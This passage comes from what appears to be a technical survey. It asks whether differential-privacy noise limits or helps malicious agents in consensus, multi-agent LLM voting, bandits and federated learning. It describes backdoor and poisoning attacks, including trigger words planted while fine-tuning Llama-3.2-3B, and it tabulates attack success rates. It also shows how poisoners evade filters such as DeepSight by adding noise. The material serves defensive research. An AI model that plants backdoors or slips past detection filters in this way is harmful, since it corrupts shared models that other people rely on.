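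Later researchers reported that a strategic attacker can exploit the noise. One defence for robots that share experience handles security and privacy separately. Each learner keeps changing which neighbours it listens to and weights their contributions to reduce the effect of false advice, while the noise protects the neighbours' private data. In tests with attackers, this defence was 8.32 times faster than existing methods without privacy and 1.41 times faster than existing private methods. Speed is an indirect measure of resistance to false advice, but this separation makes sense because the learner can reject bad contributions without relying on the noise.

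### False payoffs among neighbours

Agents can also mislead each other by misstating how well they are doing. *Evolution of cooperation in malicious social networks with differential privacy mechanisms* (2021) studies agents in a network who repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents learn from their own payoffs and their neighbours'. A malicious agent reports a falsely low payoff to neighbours who cooperate and a falsely high one to neighbours who defect, which makes defection look more attractive.

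An agent computes its reward as a weighted average of its own payoff and the payoffs its neighbours report, with weights proportional to the payoffs themselves. An inflated report therefore raises the average in two ways, because both the number and its weight are larger. Suppose an agent and its three neighbours each earned 3, but one neighbour claims 9. That neighbour's weight rises from 25% to 50%, and the computed reward rises from 3 to 6.

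The proposed defence replaces each weight w with a new one proportional to e^(εw). At ε = 1, the malicious neighbour's weight drops to 32% and the reward to 4.9. At ε = 0.1, they drop to 26% and 4.5. The formula comes from the exponential mechanism, but in the proof that the method resists malicious agents, it serves to calculate weights and not to draw an outcome at random. The improvement in this example thus comes from making the weights more equal. Giving everyone the same weight would work slightly better and needs no ε, although it still lets the false 9 into the average. (The next section turns to methods that discard such extreme values.)

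The proof gives a range of ε in which the adjustment is supposed to help. Both ends of the range are fractions whose denominator is the difference between the largest and smallest weights of the malicious neighbours. In the simplest case, with only one malicious neighbour, that difference is zero, so the range is undefined and the formula gives a designer no guidance.

### Random votes among language-model agents

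Groups of agents built on large language models exchange advice in ordinary text. An agent may revise its answer after reading what the others wrote, so one false statement can spread through the group. In 2025, researchers began applying randomised smoothing to the joint decisions of such groups. Randomised smoothing repeats a decision many times with random changes to its inputs and returns the most common answer.

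The best-known version adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to numerical inputs. If one answer comes up with probability p > ½, it stays the most common answer under any change to the inputs smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 1 and p = 0.9, the limit is 1.28. Because this guarantee covers only changes up to a certain size, it suits small errors better than a malicious agent who can send anything. Differential privacy covers any replacement of one agent's report, however extreme.

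Another version leaves out messages at random, which does cover arbitrary false messages. Suppose 20 agents each write a recommendation, and a program makes a decision after reading three of them, chosen at random. A particular agent's message appears in 15% of runs and has no effect on the rest. A malicious agent can therefore lower the leading answer's share by at most 15 percentage points and raise another answer's share by at most 15. If the leading answer would win more than 65% of runs with honest messages, it stays in the lead whatever the malicious agent writes. More malicious agents require a larger majority:

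| Malicious agents out of 20 | Runs that include at least one of them | Share the leading answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 65% |
| 2 | 28% | 78% |
| 3 | 40% | 90% |
| 4 | 51% | no share is enough |

A single run satisfies the looser (ε, δ) form of differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.15. This guarantee holds for every set of messages, but it still allows the malicious agent some influence over the answer. Taking the most common answer over many runs removes this influence completely when the group mostly agrees, but offers no guarantee when opinion is closely divided. For example, a malicious agent could still tip a 55–45 split.

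The program also has to estimate the shares from a limited number of runs. With 100 runs, the estimate for an answer whose true share is 80% is typically off by about four percentage points, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. More runs make the vote more reliable but, by the composition rule, weaken the privacy of the individual messages. The weaker privacy doesn't matter to a designer who only wants to resist sabotage.

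The calculation assumes that the honest agents write their recommendations before they read the malicious agent's. If they have discussed the question with it, they may repeat its false claims, and leaving out its message no longer removes its influence. The vote also can't correct a mistake that most of the honest agents share.

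## Agreeing on an average when some agents lie

Groups of sensors or robots often have no central program to collect their messages and take a vote, as in the last example. They agree on a number by repeatedly mixing their values with their neighbours', a method called average consensus. A single malicious agent can control the result, and adding noise does not prevent this. Designers therefore add a filter that discards suspicious values, but noise makes those values harder to recognise.

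### One agent that never changes its value

Agent i starts with a reading xᵢ(0) and in every round moves towards its neighbours' values:

xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k)).

The weights are symmetric, so agent j loses whatever agent i gains from it, and the sum of all the values stays the same. If the network is connected and each agent's weights add up to less than 1, every value converges to the average of the starting readings. *Differential Privacy on Affine Manifolds* (2026) uses this rule with noisy messages in place of the true values.

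Suppose five thermometers in a greenhouse read 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees. Each hears from all the others, and every weight is 1/5. After one round, they all hold the average, 20. (In larger networks, agents hear from only a few neighbours and need many rounds.)

Now suppose the thermometer that read 20 sends 40 in every round and never updates. The other four hold 24 after one round, 37.9 after ten and 39.8 after twenty. Ramos, Silvestre and colleagues (2025), in *Average consensus with resilience and privacy guarantees without losing accuracy*, prove more generally that if some agents' values settle at numbers they choose, the honest agents end up at weighted averages of those numbers, whatever the honest agents' own readings were.

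If every agent added mean-zero noise to its messages, the honest thermometers would still drift to 40 on average, because the update rule is linear. The privacy guarantee doesn't limit this attack either, because it covers a change in one agent's starting value, whereas the malicious agent sends a new false message in every round.

### Why a private group can't reach the exact average

Most research on private consensus addresses opponents who try to infer the agents' starting values from their messages, rather than agents who lie. Wang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Consensus for Time-Delay Multi-agent Systems*, for example, protect against eavesdroppers and curious agents in networks with delays. Tallapragada, Nozari and Cortés (2015), in *Differentially Private Average Consensus*, prove that no differentially private algorithm can guarantee convergence to the exact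 average.

The thermometer example illustrates the proof. If the first thermometer reads 19 instead of 18, the average rises from 20 to 20.2. If an algorithm always converges to the exact average, then after enough rounds all the agents are within 0.1 of the correct average with a probability of at least, say, 0.999.

The other four agents' values depend only on their own readings and the messages they receive. Some message histories bring these four values within 0.1 of 20. If the first reading is 18, the probability that one of these histories occurs is at least 0.999. If it is 19, these histories lead to the wrong average, so the probability is at most 0.001. Differential privacy therefore requires 0.999 ≤ e^ε · 0.001, so ε must be at least 6.9. Waiting longer brings the probabilities closer to 1 and 0, so no finite ε is large enough.

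Like the lower bound for choosing among public outcomes, this result holds even if every agent is honest. The best a private group can do is reach a random value whose mean is the true average. Tallapragada and colleagues achieve this with messages yᵢ(k) = xᵢ(k) + ηᵢ(k) and the rule

xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (yⱼ(k) − yᵢ(k)) + sᵢ · ηᵢ(k).

The noise ηᵢ(k) comes from a Laplace distribution with scale cᵢ · qᵢᵏ, which shrinks from round to round, and sᵢ sets how much of its own noise an agent keeps. For n agents with privacy parameters εᵢ, the variance of the final value can't fall below

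(2δ²/n²) · Σᵢ 1/εᵢ²,

where δ is the largest difference in a starting value that the guarantee covers. The group reaches this minimum if each agent adds noise with scale δ/εᵢ to its reading once, at the start, and then follows the ordinary rule. If the readings keep changing, however, the agents have to keep adding noise.

With δ = 1 and ε = 0.1 for everyone, the final value has a standard deviation of 6.3 degrees for five thermometers and 2 degrees for fifty. If a trusted server added noise only to the average of fifty readings, the noise would need a standard deviation of 0.28 degrees. Tallapragada and colleagues simulated their method a million times with fifty agents at this ε, and the final values formed a bell curve centred on the true average.

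### Discarding the extremes

Fiore and Russo (2018), in *Resilient consensus for multi-agent systems subject to differential privacy requirements*, combine noisy messages with a filter. The designer chooses f, the largest number of malicious agents that the network should tolerate. In each round, every honest agent does the following:

1. It sends its value plus Laplace noise with scale c · qᵏ, where q is between ½ and 1.
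2. It sorts the messages it receives and discards the f largest and the f smallest.
3. It averages the remaining messages with its own value, giving each the same weight.

The filter alone stops the attack on the thermometers. With f = 1 and no noise, the agent at 18 receives 19, 21, 22 and 40. It discards 19 and 40, and moves to the average of 18, 21 and 22, which is 20.3. The other three honest agents all move to 20.7, and the group settles there. A report of 1,000 would have had the same effect as 40, because the honest agents would have discarded it too. The filter keeps the result within the range of the honest readings, because any false value that survives lies between honest ones. It doesn't identify the malicious agent or recover the honest average of 20.

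The filter also discards honest messages, so the network needs extra connections. Suppose the agents in one group all hold 18, those in another all hold 22, and each agent hears from only one member of the other group. With f = 1, every agent discards that one message as an extreme, and the groups never agree. Fiore and Russo require the network to be (2f + 1)-robust, which means that of any two separate groups of agents, at least one must contain an agent that hears from at least 2f + 1 agents outside its group. Five fully connected thermometers meet this condition for f = 1 because the smaller of any two groups has at most two members, and each of them hears from at least three thermometers outside the group.

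Under this condition, the honest agents reach agreement despite up to f malicious (Byzantine) agents, which may know everything, work together and send different values to different neighbours.

Fiore and Russo simulated 25 agents in a ring, one of them malicious. Each agent sent messages to the next eight, and the honest agents' starting values came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With c = 1 and q = 0.75, the honest agents reached agreement, and over 10,000 runs the variance of the final value was about 0.05, within the theoretical range of 0.0037 to 27.4.

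This is a mild test of the filter because, apart from its noise, the malicious agent's signal swings between −0.5 and 0.5, well inside the usual range of the honest agents' starting values. Fiore and Russo also don't run the same attack without the filter, so the simulation doesn't measure how much protection the filter adds.

Fiore and Russo's privacy theorem also has a gap, because it assumes that malicious agents add the prescribed noise to their false messages, which they have no reason to do. Even the simulated attacker uses a different noise scale. Fiore and Russo leave attackers who ignore the noise rule to future work.

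### How noise weakens the filter

Suppose the four honest thermometers all hold 20, and the fifth sends 40. Without noise, 40 is the extreme value. If the honest agents add noise with scale 10, each honest message has a 7% chance of exceeding 40. An honest agent receives messages from three other honest agents, so there is a 19% chance that at least one of those messages exceeds 40. In that case, the agent discards the honest message and keeps the 40.

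Noise can also help an attacker whose messages are always filtered out. Suppose the fifth thermometer always sends 1,000. Each honest agent discards that message as the largest and also discards the smallest, which is the honest message with the lowest noise value. The two messages it keeps are therefore too high on average. In the first round, this raises the honest agents' values by an average of 0.375c, and later rounds don't reverse the rise.

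The size of this effect depends on ε. For q = 0.75, Fiore and Russo's formula gives ε = 3δ/c when there are no malicious agents. To protect a difference of 1 degree at ε = 0.1, c must be 30, and the attacker then raises the average by more than 11 degrees. Without noise, the honest agents would have stayed at exactly 20 degrees.

This example contradicts Fiore and Russo's claim that the expected final value always lies between the lowest and highest honest starting values. Their proof assumes that the noise in the messages that pass the filter still has mean zero, but whether a message passes the filter depends partly on its noise.

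### Shared learning with two separate tools

*Private and Byzantine-Proof Cooperative Decision-Making* (Dubey and Pentland, 2020) treats privacy and malicious agents as separate problems. It studies cooperative bandits, in which agents repeatedly choose among the same options and share what they learn about the rewards. The agents pool data from everyone within reach, whereas the students in the previous section chose their advisers.

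For privacy, each agent broadcasts its average reward for each option with Laplace noise added, along with the number of times it has tried that option. The sender adds the noise because a curious receiver could leave it out. Privacy increases the group's total loss by an amount that doesn't grow with time. At ε = 0.1, the extra loss per agent is at most about 12.6 times the sum of the gaps between the best option and the others.

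This method offers no protection against lies, because each agent weights the reports it receives by the number of trials the sender claims. If 199 honest agents have each tried an option 1,000 times and a malicious one claims a million trials, the malicious agent's report gets 83% of the weight.

Dubey and Pentland use a trimmed mean instead to handle malicious agents. Agents send individual rewards without noise. Each receiver uses half of them to find the range where most rewards lie, then averages the rewards in the other half that fall within that range. If a share p of the messages is false and rewards have standard deviation σ, the guarantee covers only options that are worse than the best by more than 2σ√p. With σ = 0.5 and 1% false messages, this threshold is 0.1.

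In simulations with 200 agents and five options, the filtering agents did much better than agents learning alone. But the malicious agents sent false messages with a probability of only 0.1% and drew them at random from a fixed distribution. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) reports that cooperation still lowers the group's total loss if every agent has at least 3f + 1 neighbours, where f is again the largest number of malicious agents.

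Dubey and Pentland explain that they don't combine their two methods because the trimmed mean has to be computed from individual rewards, while privacy is easier to protect by sending noisy summaries. Hiding one reward in an average takes little noise.

### Combining privacy and filtering

One way to combine the two is to accept a weaker form of privacy. In Ramos and colleagues' method, each agent adds noise to its value in the first few rounds and later subtracts all of it, so the final average is exact. The method guarantees only that no other agent can work out a starting value exactly, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility result. Even that guarantee fails if some agent hears from all the others, as in the greenhouse.

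To deal with malicious agents, the group calculates a separate average for every set of up to f agents it might exclude. With five thermometers and f = 1, that makes six averages. If the fifth thermometer always sends 40, the five averages that include it end up at 40, and the one that excludes it ends up at 20. The honest agents therefore choose 20.

The number of averages grows quickly with f. Ramos and colleagues' example with ten agents and f = 3 needs 176, and fifty agents with f = 5 would need about 2.4 million. The method also assumes that every malicious agent's value eventually settles.

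An agent can also misstate its first reading and then follow the rule. The table shows the results of both lies for the five thermometers, leaving out permanent noise.

| Method | Fifth agent always sends 40 | Fifth agent starts at 40, then follows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 40 | 24 |
| Discarding extremes | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| Ramos and colleagues | 20 | 24 |

Ramos and colleagues' method doesn't catch the second lie because the lying agent behaves exactly like an honest one with a high reading. Discarding extreme readings works against both lies, but it would also discard an accurate reading from a thermometer in a hot corner.

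Robots that need to agree on a position face a further problem, because filtering each coordinate separately can produce a point outside the area the honest robots span. For example, if three robots are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median of each coordinate is 0, but (0, 0, 0) isn't on the triangle between them. In *Privacy-Preserving Resilient Vector Consensus*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) address this by using a centerpoint, a version of the median for several dimensions, and they add Gaussian noise to the messages. They also replace ordinary differential privacy with a form that hides small differences in position better than large ones, which requires less noise.

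Another solution is to filter first and add noise afterwards. *Giskard* (2026) does this for groups that train a shared model. The participants use secure multiparty computation, which lets them calculate a joint result without revealing their individual contributions, so the filter works on exact values and the noise goes into the result. In tests with 11,850 participants, 24% of them malicious, this gave higher accuracy than adding noise to each contribution before filtering, at the same level of privacy. The tests simulated the secure computation with ordinary calculations, so they measure the benefit of moving the noise but not the overhead of the encryption.

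If participants have to add the noise themselves, it still conflicts with filtering, but Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) find an exception in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*. They study how much worse a jointly trained model does on new data than on its training data. When malicious participants are present and there is little noise, adding more widens this gap. But once there is enough noise that malicious participants can't tell whether a particular record is in the honest participants' data, adding more narrows it. They show that attackers need this information to do the most damage, so the noise weakens the attack. However, more noise still makes the model fit its training data less well.

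## Poisoned contributions to shared models and statistics

Federated learning lets phones, hospitals and banks train a shared model without handing over their data. A server sends the current model to some of the participants. Each of them trains it briefly on its own data and returns an update, which is a list of changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates and starts another round. A malicious participant can poison the model by training on false data or by sending a false update. Some attackers want the model to perform badly in general. Others plant a backdoor, so that the model works normally except on inputs that contain a trigger the attacker chose.

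Noise can limit this damage if the server adds it to the combined result. But in many systems each device adds noise before sending anything, so that nobody has to trust the server, and a malicious device can exploit this.

### Clipping updates and adding noise centrally

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) explains why plain averaging is easy to attack. If 24 participants with equal amounts of data take part in a round, the server divides each update by 24. An attacker who multiplies its update by 24 therefore gets the whole change into the model. Late in training, the honest updates are small and barely counteract it.

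With central differential privacy, the server does the following in each round:

1. It measures the length of each update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If the length exceeds a limit S, it shrinks the update to length S. This step is called clipping.
2. It averages the clipped updates.
3. It adds Gaussian noise to the average, with a standard deviation proportional to S.

With updates clipped to S = 3 and 24 participants, no single update can move the average by more than 3/24, or 0.125. Clipping alone ensures this, and it also sets the sensitivity that determines how much noise the server needs to add. The noise has mean zero, so it doesn't cancel the shift an attacker causes, though it can mask a small one.

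### What k poisoners can change

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turn the general bound for coalitions into a bound on poisoning. Let C be a cost, never negative, that measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. Changing k training records can lower the probability that C exceeds any given level by a factor of at most e^(kε), so the average of C can't fall by more than that factor either:

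average cost after poisoning ≥ e^(−kε) · average cost before.

To cut its cost by a factor of τ, an attacker must therefore change at least (ln τ)/ε records. The same reasoning limits the probability of a successful attack to e^(kε) times what it would be with honest data. This factor grows very quickly:

| Poisoned records | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
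| 10 | 1.1 | 2.7 | about 22,000 |
| 100 | 2.7 | about 22,000 | about 10⁴³ |

Suppose a model trained on honest data has a 1% chance of making the mistake the attacker wants. At ε = 1, four poisoned records could raise that chance to as much as 55%, and with five the guarantee offers almost no protection. At ε = 0.1, ten poisoned records could raise it to at most 2.7%.

Under the strict form of differential privacy, no finite number of poisoned records can bring the attacker's cost to zero. Most private training satisfies only the looser (ε, δ) form, which protects less. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, Ma and colleagues' formula no longer rules out a cost of zero once 13 records are poisoned, even if the cost starts at its maximum.

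The protection against poisoning also depends on whether the privacy guarantee covers everything a participant sends or only a single record. Under a single-record guarantee, a malicious hospital that submits 500 false records counts as 500 poisoners.

### Tests of the protection

Ma and colleagues attacked private learners. In one test, the attacker altered up to 100 of 310 orthopaedic patients' records to try to make a model trained with ε = 0.1 classify a group of abnormal spines as normal. In another, altering 100 of 1,598 wine records (6.3%) pushed the predicted quality of a bad wine towards the top mark at ε = 1. They report how close the model came to the attacker's target, but not how often an attack succeeded or how much the noise reduced accuracy. Their attacks had less effect than the bound allows. For example, altering ten of 317 artificial records made little difference at ε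 = 0.1.

Naseri and colleagues measured backdoor success and model accuracy in federated learning, with one attacker in every round. In the digit data, the attacker turned one corner pixel white and labelled the image as a zero. In the photographs, it labelled red cars as cats. The table shows how often the backdoor worked after 300 rounds.

| Data | Attackers per round | No defence | Clipping only | Clipping and a little noise | Central differential privacy |
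|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 of 24 | 88% | 37% | 16% | 6% (ε = 3) |
| Photographs | 1 of 10 | 90% | 26% | 14% | 8% (ε = 2.8) |
| Tweets | 1 of 99 | 95% | 43% | 35% | 15% (ε = 2.2) |
| Reddit comments | 1 of 10 | 83% | 62% | 57% | 40% (ε = 1.2) |

Clipping alone accounts for between half and four-fifths of the total fall in each row, and it hardly affected accuracy on ordinary inputs. Central differential privacy lowered accuracy from 92% to 78% on the digits, from 84% to 78% on the photographs and from 80% to 55% on the tweets. (The split between clipping and noise is rough, because the private runs had their own settings.)

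The noise looks even less useful when the clipping limit is tighter. When Naseri and colleagues reduced the limit for the digits from 5 to 3 and added no noise, the backdoor worked only 7% of the time and accuracy stayed at around 90%. Differential privacy at ε = 3 gave almost the same protection, with accuracy 12 percentage points lower. They conclude that differential privacy defends better than clipping, but in their summary they compare it with the looser limit of 5.

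Every defence works less well when there are more attackers. With 50 attackers among 100 participants in the digit task, clipping the updates reduced the backdoor's success rate from 98% to 47%. Adding a little noise reduced it further to 42% but lowered accuracy by another seven percentage points.

### Newer tests and guarantees

*Amulet* (2025) presents a software library for studying how defences against one risk affect others. In one test, it fine-tunes Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, to classify sentences as positive or negative. The attacker adds a trigger word to some of the 67,349 training sentences and gives them a label of its choice. The defence is DP-SGD, the standard method of private training. At each step, it clips every record's gradient to limit how much that record can change the model, then adds noise to the sum of the gradients.

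| Poisoned sentences | Success with no defence | Success at ε = 8 | Success at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (0.01%) | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| 67 (0.1%) | 99% | 4% | 2% |
| 673 (1%) | 99.95% | 55% | 50% |
| 3,367 (5%) | 100% | 97% | 99% |

Private training lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points at ε = 8 and by up to 7.6 points at ε = 1. *Amulet* explains the results by the bound for k poisoned records, but that bound can't explain why private training worked against 67 of them. At ε = 1 it allows an increase by a factor of e^67, which is too large to be a useful limit. More likely, a few unusual sentences have little influence once training clips their gradients, whereas thousands of them pull the model in the same direction.

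The tests also suggest that the amount of noise made little difference. Lowering ε from 8 to 1 reduced accuracy by four to six points and the attack's success by less than five. *Amulet* did not test clipping alone, but it cites an earlier analysis that attributes the whole benefit to clipping. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) tested clipping alone, but against random label errors, which are easier to resist than errors chosen by an attacker. Clipping improved accuracy when up to 40% of the labels were wrong, but not at 50%.

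*Amulet* also tested ONION, a filter that removes out-of-place words from the text. It kept the attack's success near 8% regardless of how many sentences the attacker poisoned, and lowered accuracy by about two points. Against this trigger, the filter was much better than private training once 1% of the data was poisoned. The filter works only if the trigger is an odd word that it can find, while clipping and noise don't depend on what the trigger looks like.

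To guarantee a particular prediction, a designer can train many private models and have them vote. Suppose 90% of them give one label and 10% the other. Under the strict form of differential privacy, R poisoned records can raise the 10% to at most 10% · e^(Rε), so the majority label still wins as long as Rε is below ln 5, or 1.61. The vote can therefore withstand one poisoned record at ε = 1 and 16 at ε = 0.1. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) obtains stronger guarantees for DP-SGD by using the smallest possible δ for every value of ε, instead of a single (ε, δ) pair. It also covers attackers who slightly alter the input at prediction time. Its tests use small images of digits and objects, and training enough models for the vote takes a lot of computation.

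### A floor that noise can't lower

Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, ask how good a private model can be when f of the n participants are malicious and the server is trustworthy. They prove that in the worst case, the error of any algorithm is at least a constant times

(f/n) · G² + (1 + f/n) · d · G² · ln(1/δ) / (ε² · (n − f)²).

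Error is the squared length of the gradient for the honest participants' combined data, which is zero for the best model. G measures how much the honest participants' data differ, and d is the number of parameters.

The first term comes from the malicious participants and doesn't contain ε, so a designer can't reduce it by adding noise. If honest participants all had the same data, G would be zero and any deviation would stand out. When their data differ, the server can't always tell a malicious update from an honest but unusual one. The second term is the error that privacy adds. With 10,000 participants, 1,000 of them malicious, 10,000 parameters, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the first term is 0.1 · G² and the second is only about 0.006 · G². If the group grows while the share of attackers stays the same, only the second term shrinks.

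Xiang and colleagues describe plain averaging as highly vulnerable, so their algorithm filters the updates before adding noise. A filter can react strongly when one honest participant's data change, which would normally require a lot of noise. To avoid this, the server first mixes each update with the previous round's published result. If that result gets 90% of the weight, a change in one participant's update shrinks to a tenth of its size before it reaches the filter, so the server can add less noise. For a broad class of well-behaved problems, the remaining error matches the lower bound up to a constant.

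The privacy guarantee in this work covers only honest participants. It limits what others can learn about them, and the filter handles the attackers.

### Random answers from each device

Now suppose nobody trusts the server. A company wants to know what share of phones have a certain setting switched on, and each phone randomises its answer before sending it. In randomised response, a phone whose true answer is 0 or 1 sends the truth with probability

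p = e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

and the opposite otherwise. The two probabilities differ by a factor of e^ε, as differential privacy requires. At ε = 0.1, a phone tells the truth 52.5% of the time.

The server must correct for the false answers. If a share μ of the phones have the setting on, the expected share of 1s is (1 − p) + (2p − 1) · μ. To estimate μ, the server subtracts 1 − p from the share it received and divides by 2p − 1. Since 2p − 1 equals (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), the division multiplies the effect of every message by

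(e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1).

Without noise, changing one message from 0 to 1 would move the estimate by 1/n. With randomised response, the same change moves it by about 20/n at ε = 0.1, 4.1/n at ε = 0.5 and 2.2/n at ε = 1.

Honest phones' messages have the same exaggerated effect, but each is nearly as likely to be a 0 as a 1, so the exaggerations cancel out. A malicious phone can skip the coin toss and always send the same answer. The table shows the expected estimate if 1% of a million phones are malicious and 10% of the others have the setting on.

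| What the malicious phones do | No noise | On-device noise, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1, then randomise as instructed | – | 10.9% |
| Always send 1 | 10.9% | 20.4% |
| Always send 0 | 9.9% | 0.4% |

The server can't spot the malicious phones, because each sends a single 0 or 1 that an honest phone could easily have sent. If a trusted server instead collected the raw answers and added Laplace noise to the average, the malicious phones could move the expected result only as far as they could without noise.

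Every way of randomising a yes-or-no answer has this problem if the server averages corrected scores. For the correction to work, a phone whose true answer is 1 must score, on average, exactly 1 more than a phone whose true answer is 0. But under differential privacy, the true answer can change the probability of any event by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), the same limit that applied to the shopkeeper's lie about the bus line. The highest and lowest possible scores must therefore be at least (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) apart, and a malicious phone can send either one.

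In *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, Cheu, Smith and Ullman prove a more general result for every system in which each device sends one round of randomised messages. Attackers can distort such a system much more than they could by only lying about their data. If ε is small or there are many possible answers, a small share of attackers can hide the true distribution completely.

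One remedy is to ensure that devices actually randomise. As the table's first row shows, a phone that must toss the coin can only lie about its setting, and the expected effect of that lie is as small as it would be without noise. Enforcing the coin toss requires tamper-proof hardware or a cryptographic proof. Cheu, Smith and Ullman stress another option, cryptographic methods that reproduce central noise without a trusted server. A designer can also choose a larger ε, which weakens privacy.

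### Noise that hides poisoned updates

In federated learning, devices can run DP-SGD themselves and send updates that already contain noise. When Naseri and colleagues had everyone, including the attacker, do this with the digits at ε = 3, the backdoor's success fell from 88% to 10%. Accuracy fell to between 62% and 69% (they give both figures), compared with 78% for central noise. But when attackers skipped the noise, the backdoor worked better than with no defence. A likely reason is that honest participants had weakened their updates by clipping and adding noise, while the attackers sent theirs at full strength.

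A server could try to filter out the attackers' updates, which look different because they contain no noise. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on handwritten digits with 30 participants per round. The table shows the backdoor's success when six participants (20%) are malicious. DeepSight, Flame and Krum are filters that look for unusual updates.

| Filter | Attackers add the noise | Attackers skip the noise |
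|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 96% | 11% |
| Flame | 69% | 11% |
| Krum | 77% | 100% |

DeepSight removed 96% of the malicious updates that had no added noise and none of those that did. Attackers who add the noise therefore weaken their own attack slightly but become much harder to detect. With only two attackers and no filter, the noise weakened the attack more, from 89% to 41%. Krum failed against attackers who did not add noise because it discarded more honest updates than malicious ones.

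Li and colleagues show that attackers who coordinate can have both advantages. In tests on four datasets, such an attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against six filters. Every countermeasure the researchers tried reduced accuracy or privacy.

Another approach is to test what an update does. Nagar, Tran and Fioretto (2021), in *A Privacy-Preserving and Trustable Multi-agent Learning Framework*, state that differential privacy doesn't protect against agents who train on false labels or random data, whereas Zhu and colleagues list security against malicious participants among its benefits. In Nagar and colleagues' system, a sample of the other agents tests each updated model on their own data. The system accepts the update if the median accuracy is not much below the current model's and is close to what the sender claimed. Nagar and colleagues show that this works with high probability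 even if up to half the agents collude. But a backdoor can pass such a test because it leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged. In Naseri and colleagues' undefended digit model, accuracy was still about 88% when 90 of the 100 participants were attackers.

Whether differential privacy noise limits malicious agents or helps them depends on where it is added. If a trusted server adds the noise, it can clip and filter the exact updates first, and attackers can't avoid or imitate the noise. If each device adds its own noise, attackers can choose whether to add it, and honest messages become less informative and harder for filters to distinguish from malicious ones.

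### Paying contributors to be honest

Some contributors distort a shared model for their own benefit. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, analyse agents who exaggerate their gradients to pull the model towards their own data. Suppose N agents jointly estimate an average and one of them multiplies its gradients by a. In the long run, the distance between the estimate and that agent's own average shrinks by a factor of

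N / (a + N − 1).

For example, ten hospitals estimate an average length of stay. The overall average is 20 days, but one hospital's own average is 30. If that hospital multiplies its gradients by 11, the estimate moves 10/20 of the way towards its own average, from 20 to 25 days. Noise can also be used for sabotage as well as defence, since a firm might add it to its gradients to spoil its competitors' models.

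Chen and Wang, who designed the noisy charging method with Egerstedt to work without a central computer, now use payments between neighbouring agents instead. The payments add up to zero, so the system needs no outside money and no server to collect them. Chen and Wang prove that the benefit of manipulating a gradient shrinks to zero over time and that an agent's total gain stays finite however long training continues. The agents also reach the exact solution even if some keep manipulating their gradients, whereas the earlier method always left some error. The guarantee concerns agents who weigh payments against their own results, so an attacker willing to pay could still cause damage.

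Contributors may also supply too little data. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each mostly see a different kind of case, but each needs a model that handles both kinds. If 2% of the cases each sees are of the other's kind, one labelled case from each will usually be enough. But if Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs about 50 cases on average to get one of Bob's kind.

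Procaccia and colleagues propose that a planner ask agents to describe their data, calculate how many cases each should supply, and pay each agent exactly what its cases cost. Supplying more data then costs an agent nothing, while a false description might leave it with a model that fails on its own cases. They prove that describing the data honestly is therefore optimal. Finding the cheapest plan is computationally hard, but they give a fast method whose total cost is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. The scheme needs someone to fund the payments, and it assumes that agents label their cases correctly, so it would pay a poisoner on the same terms as everyone else.
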